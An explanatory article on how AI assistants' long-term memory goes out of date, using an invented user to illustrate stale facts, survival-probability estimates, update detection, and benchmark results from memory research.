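# How AI assistants should treat remembered facts about users that may be out of date

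## What assistants remember about users and how it goes out of date

An AI assistant with long-term memory saves information about its user and uses it in later conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer this, which spares people from explaining their job, household or diet in every new chat. A *stored fact* is a saved statement about the user, such as "User lives in Leeds". People move house, change jobs, separate and recover from illnesses, but the stored facts stay the same. If the user has since left Leeds, the statement is a *stale fact*, meaning that it was true when the assistant recorded it and no longer is, but the assistant still treats it as current.

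The companies behind these products acknowledge the problem. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a redesigned memory for ChatGPT in June 2026, gives outdated memories as one reason for the redesign. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a Gemini feature that draws on a user's email, photos and past chats. One of the known faults it lists is that the feature can miss changes in a user's life, for example by suggesting that they book an anniversary dinner with a former partner.

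Ines is an invented user. In June 2025, eighteen months ago, she told her assistant over several chats that she worked as a hospital nurse, lived with her partner Sam, was taking sertraline (an antidepressant) and was training for a marathon. Since then she has used the assistant for recipes, letters and travel plans, and has not mentioned any of those four subjects again. The assistant still stores all four facts, but any of them may no longer be true.

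### From a remark to a stored fact

An assistant's memory is a store of text separate from the language model that writes the answers, and chatting with the assistant does not normally change the model. To use a remark in a later answer, the system extracts it from the conversation, stores it, retrieves it and inserts it into the model's prompt.

Extraction picks out the remarks in a chat that are worth remembering. When Ines asks for meals she can cook ahead, she mentions that she is a hospital nurse with a week of night shifts, and a model condenses this to "User works as a hospital nurse". According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model in ChatGPT's original design did this during the conversation by calling a tool named "bio". Other designs run a separate process over many chats at once. Either way, the system has to judge which remarks will still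 matter later, and their wording is a poor guide. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, instructs the extracting model not to treat the present tense or a single purchase as proof that a fact will last.

Assistants store facts about users in several forms. ChatGPT's saved memories are a list of short items, while its redesigned memory is a summary that a background process revises as time passes. Claude's older design rewrites a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* still documents it for some business customers. Claude's newer design keeps short files by topic and adds to them during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* introduced it in August 2026. A few researchers instead write the facts into the model's weights, as in *Some Memories Must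 Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026).

Retrieval selects which stored information a new conversation receives. Some assistants put the whole store into every chat, while ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve the response. Insertion then places the selected text before the user's new message, usually among instructions hidden from the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest case as *p* = [*M* ∥ *q*], where the prompt *p* is the stored facts *M*, written as text, followed by the new question *q*. If the date of a fact is missing from *M*, the model cannot find it elsewhere.

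Users explicitly request very little of what assistants remember about them. They can tell any of the assistants to "remember this", and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a settings page where they can type in what Gemini should remember. But Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries donated by users, mostly in Europe and the United States, and found an explicit request behind only 4% of them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found 4.64% among 7,051 entries from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams looked for trigger words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed requests in unusual phrasing, though hardly enough to change the conclusion.

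Entries that users didn't request are not necessarily guesses. Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries rested directly on what the user had said. An assistant may therefore hold three kinds of fact about Ines: those she asked it to save, those she mentioned and the system saved unasked, and those the system inferred, such as "User works nights" from one week's roster. She knows about the entries she requested and may think to correct them, but she may never learn of the others. The age of an inferred fact is also hard to define, let alone record, because Ines never stated it.

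OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save health details unprompted, according to its *Your Year with ChatGPT*, and Claude leaves them out unless the user turns on a setting, so Ines asked her assistant to save the sertraline entry. Such rules do not keep all health information out of memory. Dash and colleagues found some in the stored entries of 35% of their participants.

### Why a stored fact does not show its age

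The *observation date* of a stored fact is the date on which the user last stated or confirmed it. Its *validity period* is the time during which the fact is true. Suppose Ines started her job at the hospital in March 2019, mentioned it on 10 June 2025 and resigned at the end of January 2026. The observation date is 10 June 2025, and the validity period runs from March 2019 to January 2026. If she had mentioned the job again in November 2025, the observation date would have moved to November, but the validity period would not have changed.

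An assistant can record the observation date because it took part in the conversation, but it usually doesn't know the validity period. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh tested their system on simulated users partly because even a long record of real conversations seldom shows when a fact stopped being true. Some research systems at least keep the two kinds of time apart. *Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that sorts the dates in a user's question into separate fields for when an event happened and when it was discussed.

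Assistants' memories often lack even the date when a fact was observed. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* (2025), a security researcher's blog post, reproduced the memory text that ChatGPT had in its context in May 2025. Saved memories carried a date, as in "[2025-05-04]. The user lives in Seattle". A profile that the system had compiled from past chats contained the entry "User is based in Seattle", with the label "Confidence=high" but no date. The researcher got the text by asking the model to print it, which can make the model invent text, but checked the result on two accounts. OpenAI has since rebuilt the feature, but the two entries still illustrate how one fact can keep its date in one part of a memory and lose it in another.

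Summaries are especially prone to this. A paragraph that merges remarks from twenty chats can combine facts from as many as twenty dates, but its present-tense sentences leave those dates out. Using the date when the system last rewrote the paragraph doesn't solve the problem, because it makes old facts look new. Zaman and Hoque found that some of ChatGPT's entries recorded passing complaints as standing traits, such as a user who "experiences a persistent dry cough".

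Relative time expressions cause a similar loss. OpenAI gives the example of an entry stating that the user is planning a birthday party "for next Saturday". Someone reading it a year later would still take it to mean the coming Saturday. The obvious remedy is to replace the phrase with a calendar date when the entry is written, but the instructions in *TiMem* (2026), a research memory system, forbid this. The model that summarises a session must keep phrases such as "last night" and "last week" and must never calculate a date from a timestamp. The rule is presumably meant to prevent miscalculated dates. It does no harm as long as the summary is kept with the date of its session, but it does a good deal if the two are separated, because the reader can no longer work out when "last night" was.

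A model also needs today's date to work out how old a dated entry is. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models account for elapsed time. They built 1,864 conversations in which a model had looked something up and the user later asked a question that the old result might answer. They varied the time before that question, and human annotators judged whether the model should reuse the result or look again. Without timestamps, the models agreed with the annotators about as often as random guessing would. With a timestamp on every message, none reached 65% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The result with timestamps comes from 2025 models handling search results and bookings, so it is weak evidence about how a current assistant handles a remembered fact such as a user's job. The result without timestamps is more likely to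 hold for later models, since a model can't work out how much time has passed if the input doesn't record it.

### Explicit update, implicit conflict and silent expiry

Ines may tell the assistant, "I no longer work at the hospital." This is an *explicit update*, a user's statement that an earlier fact has changed. It is the easiest case to recognise, but storing the new statement does not by itself remove the old one. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes how an assistant can save a user's new religious beliefs, keep the old ones, and produce an awkward mixture of both.

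Perhaps more often, she says something that only makes sense if the old fact is false, such as asking for ideas to decorate her classroom without mentioning the hospital. An *implicit conflict* is a later remark that implies that an earlier fact is no longer true, without mentioning that fact. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines the idea formally. In one of its examples, a user who once said that they lived in Seattle now talks about setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In another, a user who cycles to work every day reports a broken leg. The second example is a *propagated conflict*, in which a change in one part of the user's life, here health, makes a fact about another part, the commute, untrue. Real assistants' memories have held such pairs together. The technology site Thurrott quotes an OpenAI FAQ on the older saved memories, which could contain both "I'm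 training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle".

Sam moves out, and Ines, who uses the assistant for recipes, has no reason to mention it. This is *silent expiry*: a fact stops being true and nothing in any conversation indicates it. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh contrast a bagel for breakfast, which is out of date by the next day, with a job as a teacher, which may hold for years. Nobody tells the assistant that the bagel is out of date. Ines's marathon falls between the two. Training plans commonly last four or five months, so whatever race she had in mind in June 2025 has very probably taken place, though she may be preparing for another. The assistant's only clues to a silent expiry are the kind of fact and its age, and it can't work out the age if the observation date is missing.

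Some stored facts look out of date to the user but were wrong from the start. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes a parent with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. The photos suggest a love of golf, but the parent was there for a son who plays. Grush once ran a pretend investment for fun, and almost six months later the assistant reported how much the imaginary shares had gained. Dating the entries would not have helped in either case, because they were never true.

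Other stored facts are true but irrelevant to the question. In Venkatachary's example, a user with an upcoming marathon asks what socks to buy and gets advice only on running socks. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on cases in which a stored fact from one area of life had no bearing on the question. For the median model, the fact distorted the answer in 53% of cases. They had searched for cases that made models fail, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. If Ines gets advice only on running socks, she can't tell from the answer whether the assistant has an outdated fact or is overusing a current one.

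### Acting on what is over, and forgetting what is not

The harm a stale fact causes depends on how the assistant uses it, so each of Ines's four facts can be harmful in some answers and harmless in others.

| Stored fact, June 2025 | A harmful use in December 2026 | A harmless use in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works as a hospital nurse | Drafting a loan application that names the hospital as her employer, after she has resigned | Explaining a blood test in clinical terms, which she knows whether or not she still nurses |
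| Lives with her partner Sam | Opening a holiday plan with "you and Sam", after a separation | Offering a recipe for two without naming Sam; at worst there are leftovers |
| Takes sertraline | Checking a new painkiller against sertraline alone, after a switch to another medicine | Reminding her, for a form on past treatment, that she mentioned sertraline in June 2025 |
| Is training for a marathon | Setting a 30-kilometre run for Sunday, after an injury ended her running | Finding her 2025 training plan when she asks for it |

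*Stale use* is an answer that relies on a stale fact as if it were current. The form on past treatment and the old training plan do not count, because the stale facts appear in them as history. The recipe does count if Sam has gone, but it does Ines almost no harm.

An assistant that discarded every personal fact after a few weeks would avoid using stale ones, but it would also doubt or forget facts that are still true. If Ines still takes sertraline, an assistant that has dropped the entry may miss a drug interaction. If she and Sam are happily together, asking whether they still are is at best odd. Assistants also make this error without forgetting anything. Venkatachary reports that Gemini may treat an upcoming application deadline as past.

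Vijayvargiya and Lokesh measured both errors in the same systems. They simulated users over 700 to 1,500 days and asked a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, about facts it held in added weights. The correct answer was the fact itself while it was valid and "Unknown" after it had expired. With PCGrad, a training method that protects old knowledge when a model learns something new, the model answered 82% of questions about valid facts correctly and none of those about expired facts. With their own system, which lets each memory fade at its own rate, it answered 68% and 59% correctly. A test limited to valid facts would therefore have ranked PCGrad first. Commercial assistants mostly keep facts as text, so these percentages do not carry over to them.

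## Estimating from its age whether a fact is still true

If an assistant records when it learned each fact, it can use a fact's age to estimate whether it is still true. For example, Ines mentioned her hospital job eighteen months ago. Nearly everyone who has a job still has it a month later, but many have left eighteen months later, so the entry becomes less reliable as it ages. How quickly that happens depends on the kind of fact.

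### Survival probability, hazard rate and half-life

The *survival probability*, S(t), is the probability that a fact true on its observation date is still true after a time t. The simplest model assumes that facts of one kind end at a constant rate:

S(t) = exp(−λt)

Here λ is the *hazard rate*, the rate at which facts that are still true stop being true. The *half-life* is the time S takes to fall to one half, which in this model is ln 2/λ, or about 0.69/λ.

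Suppose people in jobs like Ines's have a 20% chance of leaving each year. Then S is 0.8 after one year, so λ = −ln 0.8 = 0.223 per year and the half-life is 3.1 years. After eighteen months, S = exp(−0.223 × 1.5) = 0.72. If 100 users had an entry like hers, an assistant that treated every entry as current would be wrong about 28 of them, while deleting them all would lose 72 true facts.

### How long people keep their jobs

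American job statistics support a figure close to 20%. The best-known statistic is that the median employee had been with their employer for 4.1 years in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.1 years in January 2026*. This measures how long people have been in jobs they still hold, not how long a typical job lasts.

The share of employees who had been with their employer for a year or less is more useful here. EconoTimes' *Median U.S. Job Tenure Rebounds to 4.1 Years in January 2026* (2026) gives it as 20.6%. If a hospital always has 1,000 employees and 206 of them joined within the past year, then 206 of the people who worked there a year ago must have left. So in a workforce of stable size, the share of recent arrivals equals the chance that someone employed a year ago has since left. In a growing workforce, some newcomers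 fill new jobs, so the chance is slightly lower than that share.

Employees evidently leave at a higher rate early in a job than later. If 20.6% left every year, half would be gone after 3.0 years, but the median tenure implies that this takes 4.1 years. Only 10% would remain after ten years, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *30 percent of workers age 25 and over had been with employer* puts the share with ten or more years at 30%. That figure leaves out workers under 25, who are too few to explain a threefold gap.

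People become less likely to leave a job the longer they have held it. One cause is that people soon leave jobs that don't suit them. Another is that a group's average rate of leaving falls over time even if each person's rate stays the same, because those most likely to leave tend to go first. If 50 of 100 new employees have a 60% chance of leaving each year and the other 50 have a 5% chance, about a third of the group leaves in the first year. After three years nearly all of the first 50 have left, and the yearly rate among those who remain is about 9%. Long service is therefore evidence that someone is the kind of employee who tends to stay.

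For a job that had already lasted *a* years on the observation date, the chance that it lasts another *t* is F(*a* + *t*)/F(*a*), where F(*a*) is the share of jobs that last at least *a* years. If people leave at a constant rate, *a* cancels out, but in real workplaces it seems to matter a great deal. MRA's *U.S. Employers See Turnover Hold Steady* (2026), a survey by an American employers' association, found a yearly turnover of 21.7%, with 65% of departures in the first two years of employment. If 30% of staff have been there for less than two years, which fits the official figure of 20.6% for one year or less, then 217 of every 1,000 employees leave in a year, 141 from the 300 newest and 76 from the other 700. Those are yearly rates of about 0.47 and 0.11, which give a new employee a 0.49 chance of still being in the job after eighteen months and an established one a 0.85 chance.

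Ines started at the hospital in March 2019, six years before she mentioned the job, so 0.85 is the better estimate for her. An assistant that has stored only "User works as a hospital nurse" doesn't know about those six years and has to use the average of about 0.72. A start date that comes up in conversation is therefore worth storing. The user's age, if known, is also worth storing, because EconoTimes reports a median tenure of 3.0 years for workers aged 25 to 34 and 9.6 years for those aged 55 to 64.

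The statistics also count departures from an employer, which don't always make the entry out of date. A nurse who moves to another hospital is still a hospital nurse. Ines will probably stay in her occupation longer than she stays with her current employer, so an assistant should estimate separately whether each fact is still true, even if she mentioned both in the same sentence.

### Homes, partners, illnesses and events

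Household surveys commonly ask whether people lived at the same address a year earlier, and the share who did not can go into the formula as the yearly chance of moving. As with jobs, this chance varies widely between groups, for example between renters and owners. The entry's wording also matters, because a move across Leeds makes a street address false but leaves "User lives in Leeds" true.

It is harder to estimate whether a relationship has ended. Official registers record divorces, which can come long after a couple has separated, and they usually don't record when unmarried couples separate. Unmarried couples who live together also separate more often than married ones. If Ines and Sam are unmarried, an estimate based on a divorce rate would overstate the chance that the entry about Sam is still true.

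Illnesses can last from days to a lifetime. "User has flu" is almost certainly false a month later, whereas "User has type 1 diabetes" will stay true. Depression can end and come back. The illness only partly determines how long someone takes a medicine. A course of antibiotics ends on a set day, and someone with type 1 diabetes needs insulin for life, though the product and dose may change. Some people stop taking sertraline within weeks because of side effects, while others take it for years, so the rate of stopping is high at first and then falls, as does the rate at which people leave jobs. If a user has stopped taking it, the assistant can't conclude that they have recovered, because they may have switched to another medicine.

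The curve for Ines's marathon training is different because training ends by the date of the race, however old the entry is. If the assistant knows that date, S stays close to 1 until then and drops to almost nothing afterwards. Ines didn't name a race, but judging by the usual length of a training plan, hers is no later than about November 2025.

| Stored fact, June 2025 | Assumption | Survival probability in December 2026 |
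|---|---|---|
| Works as a hospital nurse | 0.11 a year, the rate for established staff | 0.85 |
| Lives with her partner Sam | 5% chance a year of separating | 0.93 |
| Takes sertraline | 35% chance a year of stopping or switching | 0.52 |
| Is training for a marathon | The race took place by November 2025 | Close to 0, unless she has entered another |

The 5% and 35% are made-up round numbers used only to show the arithmetic. A real assistant would need rates for people like Ines. It could not get them from the wording of the entries, because a fact's content alone is a poor predictor of how long it stays true.

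Event dates also affect which facts a memory system should retrieve. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, September 2026) describes a system that gives a deadline more weight as it approaches and very little once it has passed. Mullick and Tüzün prove that a weight that only falls with age cannot do this, since an appointment recorded ten days ago may be tomorrow or may have been last week. On their benchmark's questions about past events, the system retrieved acceptable facts 88% of the time, against 65% for Mem0, a popular memory product without event dates. For example, Mem0 retrieved "Greg's birthday is this Saturday" after the birthday had passed.

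### What silence adds

Ines has never told the assistant that she left the hospital, and this is evidence too. Let *m* be the probability that, if the fact had changed, she would have mentioned it by now. If she still has the job, there is no change to mention, so silence is certain. If she has left, the probability of silence is 1 − *m*. Bayes' rule then gives

P(true | silence) = S / (S + (1 − S)(1 − *m*))

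With S = 0.72 and *m* = 0.6, this is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.28 × 0.4) = 0.87. If *m* is zero, silence provides no evidence and the result is still 0.72. Whether 0.87 is high enough to act on depends on how harmful a mistake would be in the current response.

Much therefore depends on *m*, which is small for people who seldom write. Suppose each conversation after a change has a 2% chance of revealing it. After 50 conversations, *m* is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.64, but after five it is only 0.10. With *m* that low, the estimate for Ines's job rises only from 0.72 to 0.74. Only conversations since the change count, so a recent resignation has had little chance to come up.

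The value of *m* is also small for subjects that people avoid. Someone may not mention a separation, a relapse or a dismissal because it hurts to talk about. An assistant that used one value of *m* for every subject would be too confident about the facts that are most painful to get wrong.

The assistant must also notice what the user mentions. In Mullick and Tüzün's tests, people explicitly withdrew 40 earlier statements, and the detection software caught 19 of them. If Ines would have mentioned leaving with probability 0.6 and her assistant had the same detection rate as that software, the effective *m* would be 0.6 × 19/40 = 0.29, and the estimate would fall from 0.87 to 0.78. The 19/40 rate mostly reflects the one research system tested, but any assistant should multiply *m* by its own detection rate.

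Silence can even count against a fact. The formula assumes that Ines would not talk about her job if she still had it, yet many people complain about their shifts every week. Let *c* be the probability that she would have brought the subject up again if the fact were still true. The formula becomes

P(true | silence) = S(1 − *c*) / (S(1 − *c*) + (1 − S)(1 − *m*))

With *c* = 0.8 and the earlier values of S and *m*, the result is 0.56, lower than the 0.72 based on age alone. Hobbies are the obvious case, and Mullick and Tüzün give the example of a user who hasn't mentioned fishing for six months.

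Ines stopped mentioning her job, Sam, her medicine and her running at about the same time. Four separate changes in her life could explain this, but so could one change in how she uses the assistant. She may now discuss personal matters with someone else, or with a different assistant. In that case both *c* and *m* are close to zero, and the assistant can judge each fact only by its age.

### A ranking weight is not a probability

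Mullick and Tüzün's system also uses exp(−λt), but to weight stored facts. It sorts them into eleven types, and each fact's weight fades at the rate for its type. The half-lives are 19 days for identity and relationships, 14 for intellectual interests, 12 for health and projects, 8 for hobbies, 6 for preferences, 5 for finances and obligations, 4 for practical arrangements such as flights, and 10 for facts that fit no other type.

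Employers belong to the identity type, so the weight of Ines's job has halved about 28 times since June 2025 and is now around three in a billion. This would be absurd as the probability that she still works at the hospital, because half of all employees would have to leave their jobs every 19 days, when in fact that takes about four years. The weights of her marathon and her relationship with Sam are also practically zero, although the marathon is almost certainly over and the relationship probably is not.

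The system decides which facts to retrieve first by combining each fact's weight with its similarity to the question, in shares that differ by type of fact. For finances, the weight makes up only 5% of the score, so an old rent figure can still rank first when the user asks about rent. Once competing facts are more than about twelve weeks old, their weights are so close to zero that similarity determines their order.

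The way Mullick and Tüzün chose the 19-day half-life confirms this reading. They first gave identity facts a half-life of about 289 days. Those facts then took up 64% of the top five search results, regardless of the question, so they shortened the half-life until the share fell to about 30%. They used no evidence about how long people keep jobs or partners. They also found that dividing or multiplying the identity rate by four left the ten retrieved facts at least 95% the same on average, so a half-life of 5 days would have worked about as well as one of 77. Their paper nevertheless calls exp(−λt) a "survival function", which makes the confusion more likely.

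They also tested what the fact types contribute, using 516 questions about 40 invented people whose conversations span eighteen months. The comparison system had no fact types but kept three general rules: a newer value replaces an older one for the same attribute, events expire after their date, and withdrawn statements stay hidden. It ranked the remaining facts by similarity alone. GPT-5.4 then answered each question from the ten facts each system retrieved, and another model judged the answers.

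The system with types answered 26.9% of the questions correctly and the one without types 28.7%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But with types, the number of confabulated answers, which contained false claims about the person, fell from 125 to 62 because the system declined to answer more often, mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

The comparison system also lacked the fading weights and several search steps, so this result does not show that the types alone halved the confabulation, or that the half-lives are right. Mullick and Tüzün ran a cleaner comparison on 280 questions from BEAM, a benchmark by other researchers. They kept every part of the system but gave all facts the same average settings instead of settings for each type. With types, the system answered 131 questions correctly instead of 118, mainly because it handled contradictions better. Confabulation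 fell from 84 to 72 in the first run, but a repeat gave 76 and 75, so the halving did not replicate. A version with all the rules for ageing and replacement switched off did better still, with 135 correct answers, largely because those rules had sometimes retired facts that were still current.

Treating a ranking weight as a probability becomes harmful when a system discards low-weight facts. With a 19-day half-life and a cut-off of 0.1, the system would delete Ines's job in mid-August 2025, more than five months before she resigned. Mullick and Tüzün's system doesn't delete facts this way, but it still fails to retrieve some true ones because their weights have faded. When the researchers examined failures to retrieve stable facts about a person, they attributed 12% to fading weights and 77% to missed extraction.

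An assistant can avoid confusing a fact's relevance with its truth by scoring them separately. The score for whether the fact is still true usually falls over months or years, while the score for whether it is worth retrieving for the current question can fall within days. A low relevance score is a reason to leave the fact out of an answer, but not to doubt it.

### Calendar time or conversation turns

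Some designers let facts fade with each new message rather than with calendar time. *DMF* (Stabile and Zimuel, 2026) gives the example of a user who pauses for an hour and then resumes. With a clock, the memory would fade during the pause even though the user had said nothing new. If the system counts messages instead, the same conversation always produces the same memory, which makes errors easier to reproduce.

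One design gives each message a score Ω between 0 and 1 based on features of its text, such as the share of content words and the number of names. The message's half-life, counted in messages, is ln 2/(λ(1 − ηΩ)), with defaults of λ = 0.035 and η = 0.5. An average message scores 0.44 and has a half-life of about 25 messages, while a dense technical statement scores 0.86 and has a half-life of about 35. None of these features measures how long the statement will stay true.

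In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (October 2026), Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood also measure a fact's age in turns. A fact about the user's current situation moves from working memory to a searchable archive after 46 turns if the system never retrieves it, and after 206 if the system has retrieved it ten times. They argue that how fast messages arrive should not affect the memory.

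Measuring a fact's age in messages is reasonable for ranking. A fact from five messages ago probably belongs to the current topic, even if the user went to lunch in between. But a message count can overstate or understate how likely a fact is to have changed. A talkative user can send 46 messages in an afternoon, when hardly anybody changes jobs. Ines might take a year and a half to send 46, and her job could have ended at any point in that time without changing the count. Using calendar time doesn't have to make errors hard to reproduce, since a system that logs the date of each message and question can recreate its state exactly.

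The number of conversations matters when estimating whether a fact is still true, because it determines how many chances the user has had to mention a change. The estimate should include calendar time in S and the number of conversations in *m*. An eighteen-month-old fact is more likely to still be true after 200 relevant conversations without a contradiction than after three.

Mullick and Tüzün combine the two approaches. Their design measures age by calendar time for deadlines and preferences, and by time since the user's last session for relationships and hobbies. Facts mentioned in more sessions fade more slowly. They have not tested these measures against each other. Edogun and colleagues' results don't show which works better either. Their memory system beat a simple search of the transcript by 6.8 percentage points on four kinds of question, but by default its ranking ignores the fading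 weight.

Their system also resets a fact's weight to full strength each time it retrieves the fact. This makes sense for relevance, since a fact that was useful once may be useful again, but retrieving a fact is not evidence that it is still true. If the assistant retrieves "User works as a hospital nurse" while answering a question about sleep, it learns nothing new about Ines's job. Treating the retrieval as a new observation date would make a stale fact look more current each time the assistant relied on it. If the assistant mentions the hospital in its answer and Ines doesn't object, however, she would probably have corrected a mistake. Her silence therefore has a high *m* and justifies some extra confidence, though less than a statement from her would.

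### Whether core facts should decay

Edogun and colleagues exempt core facts about a person from fading. They describe this as a policy decision rather than a measurement, because a statement about who the user is should not expire just because nobody has repeated it. People rarely restate their name, their first language or a permanent disability, so a long silence on these subjects is very little evidence that anything has changed. Forgetting these facts would also force users to explain basic things about themselves again.

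Mullick and Tüzün, however, found that when they let identity facts fade very slowly, those facts crowded out more relevant ones. In an early version, the identity type also held about 38% of all facts, before they moved hobbies and preferences into their own types. Anything that seems important about a person tends to get labeled "identity", including facts that change. Their own example of an identity fact is an employer, and a surname or a religion can change too. A system that marks all of these as permanent will state some of them with full confidence long after they have stopped being true.

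Much of the disagreement comes from treating importance and permanence as one property. A date of birth has a hazard rate of zero, so confidence in it should not fall with time. An employer matters a great deal to most people but has a yearly hazard rate of around 20%. The crowding that Mullick and Tüzün observed is a ranking problem, and a low ranking weight solves it without lowering confidence in dates of birth. An old record of a medicine can warrant a high ranking weight but reduced confidence. An assistant should retrieve Ines's sertraline entry whenever she asks about painkillers, however old the entry is, but it should also recognise that, at the rate assumed above, there is only about an even chance that she still takes it.

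## Recognising a change from what the user says later

A fact's age gives only an average for people like Ines, whereas her later remarks are evidence about Ines herself. How much a remark counts depends on how likely she would be to make it if the fact had changed, compared with how likely if it had not. This comparison is called the *likelihood ratio*, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a change by it:

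odds after the remark = odds before × P(remark | changed) / P(remark | unchanged)

At the rate for established staff, the chance that Ines has left the hospital is 0.15, or odds of 0.18. She then asks for ideas to decorate her classroom. Suppose 2% of nurses who had left would ask this, because a few become teachers, and 0.02% of those still at the hospital would, because a few run training courses. Nurses who had left are then 100 times as likely to ask, so the odds rise to about 18 and the chance that she has left rises to 0.95. Those percentages are invented, but any remark that fits badly with a stored fact is much more likely if the fact has changed, so current context should usually outweigh memory.

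An explicit update such as "I no longer work at the hospital" has an even higher ratio, because people rarely say it while they still work there. Some remarks that sound like news of a change have a ratio below 1, which means they make it more likely that the fact still holds.

### Why models can miss an explicit update

When a user states a change explicitly, the assistant doesn't have to infer it, but it can still answer with the old value if both values are in its prompt. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this error "stale binding" in *When Context Changes*. They gave models a series of new values for the same variable and then asked for the current one. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was almost always right when equally long prompts contained no reassignments. When the prompts did contain reassignments, it failed 333 times, and 331 of those wrong answers were earlier values of the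 right variable.

Newer models tolerate many more updates. After 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. In September 2026 the researchers reported that stronger models also failed on a much harder task, which used logs of 2,048 operations that each depended on earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18, although both got all 40 right when the prompt stated the final state. Few people change jobs more than a handful of times, so a current model should seldom give an old value for a personal fact that the user has plainly corrected.

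The small models are still useful because researchers can look inside them. Guo and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to identify the current value as the model answered. When Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 85%, compared with less than 7% when the researchers shuffled the labels. The current value was therefore available inside the model.

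Guo and colleagues trace the error to *attention*, the set of weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of its prompt. In their simplified one-layer model, each value has a score *s*, and the current value *c* competes with *k* old ones:

P(current) / P(any old value) = exp(s_c/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

T is a constant that sets how much differences in score matter, and the sum runs over the *k* old values. If all the scores are equal, the ratio is 1/*k*, so with four old values the model gives the current value one time in five. For the model to be right half the time, the current value's score would have to be about 1.4T higher than the old values' scores, since ln 4 is 1.39. The most recent value does not necessarily score higher.

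Measurements in larger models fit this account. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of attention going to old values was 19 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones. When Guo and colleagues artificially shifted attention towards the current value, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 395 of the 467 answers in which it had given an old value and kept all its correct answers, so attention was at least part of the cause. The method is hard to use in a product because a program must first work out which value is current. Stating the current value in a line before the question raised accuracy to 99% in one small Qwen model but only to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B.

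### Changes the user implies

Chao and colleagues set two conditions for an implicit conflict. An old message *m*ₒ supports a value *v*ₒ(*a*) for some attribute *a*, such as the user's city. A later message *m*ₙ conflicts with it if

*m*ₙ ⊨_K ¬*v*ₒ(*a*)

which means that the new message, combined with general knowledge K, implies that the old value no longer holds. The other condition is that no message after the old one, including the new one, explicitly says so. "I moved out of Seattle" would be an explicit update.

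The simpler kind concerns a single attribute. When the user from Seattle sets up utilities in Portland, both messages are about where they live, and the assistant only needs to know that most people have one home. This reasoning fails for attributes that can have several values at once. Someone who mentions a new friend still has the old ones, and a new employer may be a second job.

In a propagated conflict, such as the cyclist's broken leg, the new message changes a different attribute *b*, on which *a* depends. To answer a later question about getting to the office, an assistant must connect the injury with the commute, either when it learns of the injury or when it answers. A search for stored facts about commuting would easily find that the user cycles but miss the broken leg.

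### How models did on STALE in May 2026

Chao and colleagues' benchmark has 400 scenarios, half with a conflict on one attribute and half with a propagated conflict. Language models wrote the messages, and the researchers reviewed and edited them. Each pair of messages is part of a history of 50 conversations totalling about 150,000 tokens. The other conversations come from a different benchmark, and a model filtered out any that might reveal or undo the change.

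Each scenario has three questions, making 1,200 in total. In one scenario, the user enjoyed a ten-mile bike ride to the office and later complained about six more weeks in a leg cast. The *state resolution* question is directly whether the user still commutes by bike. The *premise resistance* question is a request for a scenic new cycling route to work, which assumes the old fact is still true. The *implicit policy adaptation* question is an ordinary request for the best way to get to a meeting at the office tomorrow.

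| Model | Kind of conflict | Asked directly | Old fact assumed | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same attribute | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Propagated | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same attribute | 76% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Propagated | 42% | 3.5% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Same attribute | 35% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | Propagated | 9% | 2% | 17% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the nine models, 55.2%. Qwen3.5-27B was second with 31.3%, and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The researchers' own memory system, CUPMem, scored 68.0% with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

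Both Gemini and Qwen often recognised a change when asked about it and then ignored it when planning something. *BlindToChange* (Pruthi, 2026) found a similar gap in AI agents that search the web. The agents could find a recent event, such as a museum's temporary closure, when someone asked about it. When someone asked only for an itinerary, their performance was up to 27.5 points lower, and in more than half of the failures they had not directly searched for whether the relevant fact had changed. These were facts about the world, but Ines's assistant has the same difficulty if it doesn't check whether her holiday plans still include Sam.

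One remedy is for the assistant to check its answer before sending it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a system that drafts a reply, lists the assumptions behind it and marks each as valid, stale or unknown. In the office meeting example, one assumption would be that the user can cycle. Checking it means asking the model directly whether that is still true, and models handle direct questions like this better than ordinary requests that depend on the same fact.

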